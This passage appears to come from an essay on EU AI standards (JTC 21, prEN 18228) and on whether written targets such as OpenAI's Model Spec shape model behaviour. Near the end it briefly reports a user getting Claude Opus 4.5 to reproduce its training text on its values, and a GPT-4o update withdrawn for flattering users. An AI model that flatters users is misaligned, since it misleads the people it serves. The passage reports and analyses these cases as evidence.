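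Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reports that the Commission deliberately delayed the standards to test the Code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. However, waiting may avoid locking in rules for a technology that will have changed by the time a committee finishes. Until a standard exists, the experts in JTC 21 have no formal part in setting targets for the models behind most chatbots.

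### Do standards bodies decide what AI values?

Furendal's *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* describes standards as the missing link between international principles and practice, because they turn abstract values into measurable, enforceable criteria. Taken literally, this would mean that standards bodies largely decide AI systems' values.

The drafts let the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable, so they do not support so strong a claim. The provider of a hiring tool will probably write the measurable criterion that governs it. Furendal's concern about who sits on the committees still matters, because committee members decide how much freedom the provider has.

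Many AI products also combine targets from several authors. Suppose a vendor builds its hiring tool on an OpenAI model, sending it each application with instructions on how to score it. How the model scores a career break depends partly on OpenAI's training and partly on those instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec generally gives the vendor's instructions priority over the user's, but neither can override its hard rules. The applicant gives no instructions. OpenAI aims to prevent serious harm to people other than users, but the Model Spec sets no limit on how many qualified applicants the tool may reject.

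The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to the vendor because it provides the hiring tool. The vendor can test the model, change the instructions or add human review, but it may be unable to retrain the model. A strict standard could still influence OpenAI indirectly if enough vendors refused to buy models that failed the required tests. According to *Lost in Vagueness*, current work on robustness leaves generative and general-purpose models largely uncovered, so it would give the vendor limited help.

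Standards set minimum requirements for certain high-risk uses, and most of these requirements concern procedure. The drafters have settled some value choices, as they did with the logs for irreversible harm. But because the requirements are mostly procedural, they are compatible with very different targets, including both the 1% overall cap and the 2% cap for each group.

Even this floor has limited reach, because it is voluntary and discrimination law sets its own minimum. In a few cases, however, a standard can be more than a floor. For example, a face recognition company that wants to keep the option of assessing itself has a reason to aim for exactly what the standard prescribes.

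### Evidence of changed behaviour

It is too early to expect much evidence from the European standards. The only one cited so far, EN 18286, took effect in October 2026. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how a company manages its work, so conformity would be only indirect evidence of how a model behaves.

More is known about the companies' own documents. Before Anthropic published its constitution, a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values that was not in its system prompt. According to Willison, Anthropic confirmed that it had used the text in training. This shows that the model learned the text, but not that it acts on it.

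OpenAI has tested behaviour more directly, with a set of scenarios covering as much of the Model Spec as possible. Newer models complied better than older ones. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to real improvement and a small part to judging older models by more recent rules. It acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Chan recounts that in 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after noticing that it flattered users, which conflicted with the intended behaviour. The written target helped to justify changing a model that was already in use.

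Researchers could look for a similar effect from standards by comparing hiring tools before and after their vendors adopt prEN 18228. They would need a comparison group, because the first vendors to adopt it may be the ones who were already careful. They would also have to collect error rates for each group before December 2027, while some vendors are still working without the standard.
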